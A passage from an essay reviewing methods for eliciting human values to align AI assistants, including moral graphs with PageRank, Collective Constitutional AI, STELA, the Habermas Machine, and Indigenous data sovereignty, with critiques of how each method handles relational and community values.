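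Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that two people can both speak of "fairness" and mean different things. They want assistants to openly raise conflicts between values instead of smoothing them over. The interviewer did the opposite when it told the woman that her objection didn't arise. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. Their warning is about systems that store values as plain text, but it applies equally to chatbot interviews, including the method that three of them invented.

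Researchers could test for this by having two models interview the same people a month apart. If a participant's two cards differed more than the cards of two strangers interviewed by the same model, the cards would reflect the interviewer more than the participant.

### From cards to a graph

To help an assistant choose between cards, participants also judged which values were wiser. The method counts a value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because it clarifies what really mattered. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a narrator who has always relied on discipline ends up exhausted. After talking with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily reads about it for hours and concludes that curiosity works better. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had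 become wiser. If enough participants agreed, the method added an arrow from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "when motivation is an issue". The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

A "wiser than" judgement is also a comparison, but between two values instead of two replies. It is better informed than an annotator's click, because participants see a reason for moving from one value to the other. But GPT-4 supplies that reason, in a story designed to make the change look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

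Unlike a reward model, the graph can leave two values unranked. In the homework case, participants considered neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other. But the researchers picked the winning values by scoring every card with PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages.

In the usual version of PageRank, an imaginary reader starts at a random card. At each step they follow an arrow to a wiser card 85% of the time, and otherwise jump to a random card. If no arrow leads onwards, they always jump. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. Suppose all three cards apply in the same context, and the only arrow runs from discipline to curiosity.

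| Card | Score |
|---|---|
| Igniting curiosity | 48% |
| Fostering a healthy family environment | 26% |
| Inspiring discipline | 26% |

The curiosity card beats the family card because someone happened to compare it with a weaker card, even though nobody judged curiosity wiser than family. Similarly, one practical tip determined whether a reward model scored leaving a father above staying with him. Developers could avoid choosing between cards this way by keeping every card that no other card improves on, which here means both curiosity and family.

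PageRank is used because it might rank expertise higher. In 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22%. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is promising, but it covers only one value on one question.

### What the trial showed

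The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. Of these, 97% ended up with a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two online votes on principles for a chatbot, each with 300 people. The interviews scored higher than the votes on every question about legitimacy that the researchers compared.

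These are good results for an elicitation method, but they are not evidence that an assistant would behave better, because participants had not used a model trained on the graph. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once such graphs had real consequences. An appendix to the 2024 paper describes the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value over their own, but in the main text the question was about fairness, and someone can consider an outcome fair while still preferring their own value.

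When participants chose cards that would be wise to apply to their request, they picked cards written for that request 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two requests 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards had become too general to capture much that is specific to abortion.

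They left training for later work but suggested two methods. Annotators or a language model could rate how well each reply follows the winning card, or developers could turn the graph's arrows into pairs of better and worse replies. Either way, the assistant would again learn from scores or comparisons, but the reasons behind them would be recorded.

The follow-up, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), is a small model based on Meta's Llama. To create its training data, a stronger model identified what would be worth attending to in each of a set of conversations and wrote replies accordingly. The values therefore came from a model, not from the 500 Americans. Part of the training used DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. The institute had 78 crowd workers rate the results. The workers found the replies more interesting and novel, but the institute called its findings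 "by no means conclusive". In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for this work, Klingefjord had promised an academic paper, but according to the model's page, none accompanies it.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues place the moral graph within a larger programme. They call for "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what a value is about and how it connects to people's reasons and practices. Like Sen, they object that a preference doesn't record the reasons behind it, so a value can look the same as an impulse, an addiction or social pressure.

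They also argue that preferences can't capture what an action means socially. When people applaud at a concert, for example, the clapping is itself the act of showing appreciation, not a means to some private benefit.

Developers also cannot avoid a theory of value by asking more questions. To know that keeping a promise under pressure tests integrity, they would already have to understand integrity, just as we have to understand friendship to tell a salary from a bribe.

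They also criticize unstructured text, such as a list of written principles. Suppose an AI assistant is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do, and the same problem comes up in each new case. Text can also contain slogans, which may express loyalty to a political side more than what a person cares about.

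Their remedy is to restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. A system might accept only criteria that aren't merely instrumental, or only norms that a community actually practises. It might check whether a value holds up from several points of view. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission.

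This account explains well why reasons matter, but its remedy is less convincing. A values card is also text that a language model has to interpret, and two cards could conflict over the exam just as two principles could. A grammar of values can also exclude too much. A system built to find the values behind slogans may treat "I am the River and the River is me" as a slogan. If a chatbot asked a member of Whanganui Iwi what he pays attention to, he might mention eels, clean water and his ancestors. A card listing those things would describe how he cares for the river, but not that he and the river are inseparable.

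Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. Their most detailed example is the 2023 trial. Most of the other applications they describe are sketches, such as an assistant that asks whether "healthy living" means joy in physical activity or better test results. No one seems to have trained an assistant yet on values people have expressed in this form.

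### Focus groups, public votes and a mediator

Other researchers have elicited values from groups instead of interviewing people one by one. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held focus groups for Google DeepMind. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write and vote on principles for an Anthropic model. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) published the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find common ground on political questions.

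| Process | Who took part | What it produced | Assistant trained on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 44 Americans in eight focus groups | 38 rules for chatbots | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults, online | A constitution containing 95 ideas | Yes |
| Habermas Machine | More than 5,000 people, mainly in the UK | Statements that groups could endorse | No, although the mediator learned from participants' ratings |

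Bergman and colleagues recruited women, African Americans, Latino Americans and Southeast Asian Americans, and held two focus groups with each community. Participants discussed chatbot replies that were neither clearly fine nor clearly offensive. In one example, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot tells him that after five years in industry he no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant objected that it shouldn't discourage someone from further study so quickly. Comments like this led to a rule that chatbots shouldn't assume anything about users' identity, preferences or intentions unless they have stated it.

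That rule could help with relational values, because an assistant that doesn't assume what a father means to his daughter has to ask her. But most of the participants' reasons appear only in the transcripts, not in the rules. The researchers had also chosen examples about hateful or biased speech, so people had little reason to talk about a home or a friend. They recruited people by identity and learned how a chatbot should respect that identity, but not which commitments make it up. *CALMA* (2025) goes further by letting communities decide for themselves which dimensions to judge a model's replies on. A community could make its tie to a place one of those dimensions, although the method has so far been tried only in a proof of concept with two populations.

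Huang and colleagues used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. The software sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares who agreed:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If everyone in one group agreed but only 70% of the other did, it scored 0.70 and failed, so neither group could outvote the other. But a community too small to form its own group gets no such protection. If its members make up 5% of each group and all reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is correct for values that belong to a small community's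 identity.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's existing ones. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two did equally well in language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them noticed little difference. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

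This is the only one of the three processes that led to a trained assistant, but it is the worst at capturing relational values. Votes don't record people's reasons, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also rewrote each winning statement in the form "Choose the response that...", so the model received the public's views as instructions for comparing replies.

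Users of the Habermas Machine write their opinions in their own words. A language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The group sees the statement with the most predicted support, criticises it and receives a revised one. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators. Their written opinions can include reasons and identities that a vote would leave out. But the system looks for wording that the whole group will accept, which can weaken a commitment that someone refuses to compromise on. If a Yavapai teenager wrote "You don't sell your mother", the group might settle on a sentence about consulting local communities.

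### On the community's own terms

In all of these processes, researchers decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. Work with Indigenous communities starts with the question of who should control both. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025) examines what Hawaiian educators think of using language models in computer science classes meant to revitalise their culture. It argues that AI for Indigenous communities must be created with them and respect how they make decisions. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers and educators in Hawai'i worked together to design tools for auditing AI systems.

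This work concerns teaching and auditing, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn what a place means to a people. But it raises a problem that better interviews would not solve. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* warns that, without community control, companies can train AI on Indigenous knowledge and give nothing back. Many communities therefore demand data sovereignty, which means keeping ownership of their data and deciding how others use it. A community might decide to exclude some stories from training sets. A developer who treated this refusal as missing data would repeat the mistake of economists who discarded protest responses.

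*Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique, argues that values arise from what communities do together, and that developers should ask how this happens before asking which values to optimise. If so, 500 separate conversations with a chatbot may each be accurate and still miss some of what the community values. For example, a river elder could tell a chatbot what the Whanganui means to him without having the authority to speak for the iwi.

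New Zealand's Parliament dealt with this by letting the iwi nominate one of the two people who act for the river. Developers could similarly ask the iwi to approve what an assistant says about the river, and let them withdraw that approval later. This would suit all three features of relational value, because it would concern one particular river, the people whose identity is at stake would describe it, and they could reject an account that gave the wrong reasons.

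It would also be slow, and members of a community often disagree, as the Yavapai did when 57 of them voted to sell. It wouldn't help with most relationships either, because a friendship has no council to represent it. An assistant would have to ask Ana what Ben means to her, and then avoid answering for her.
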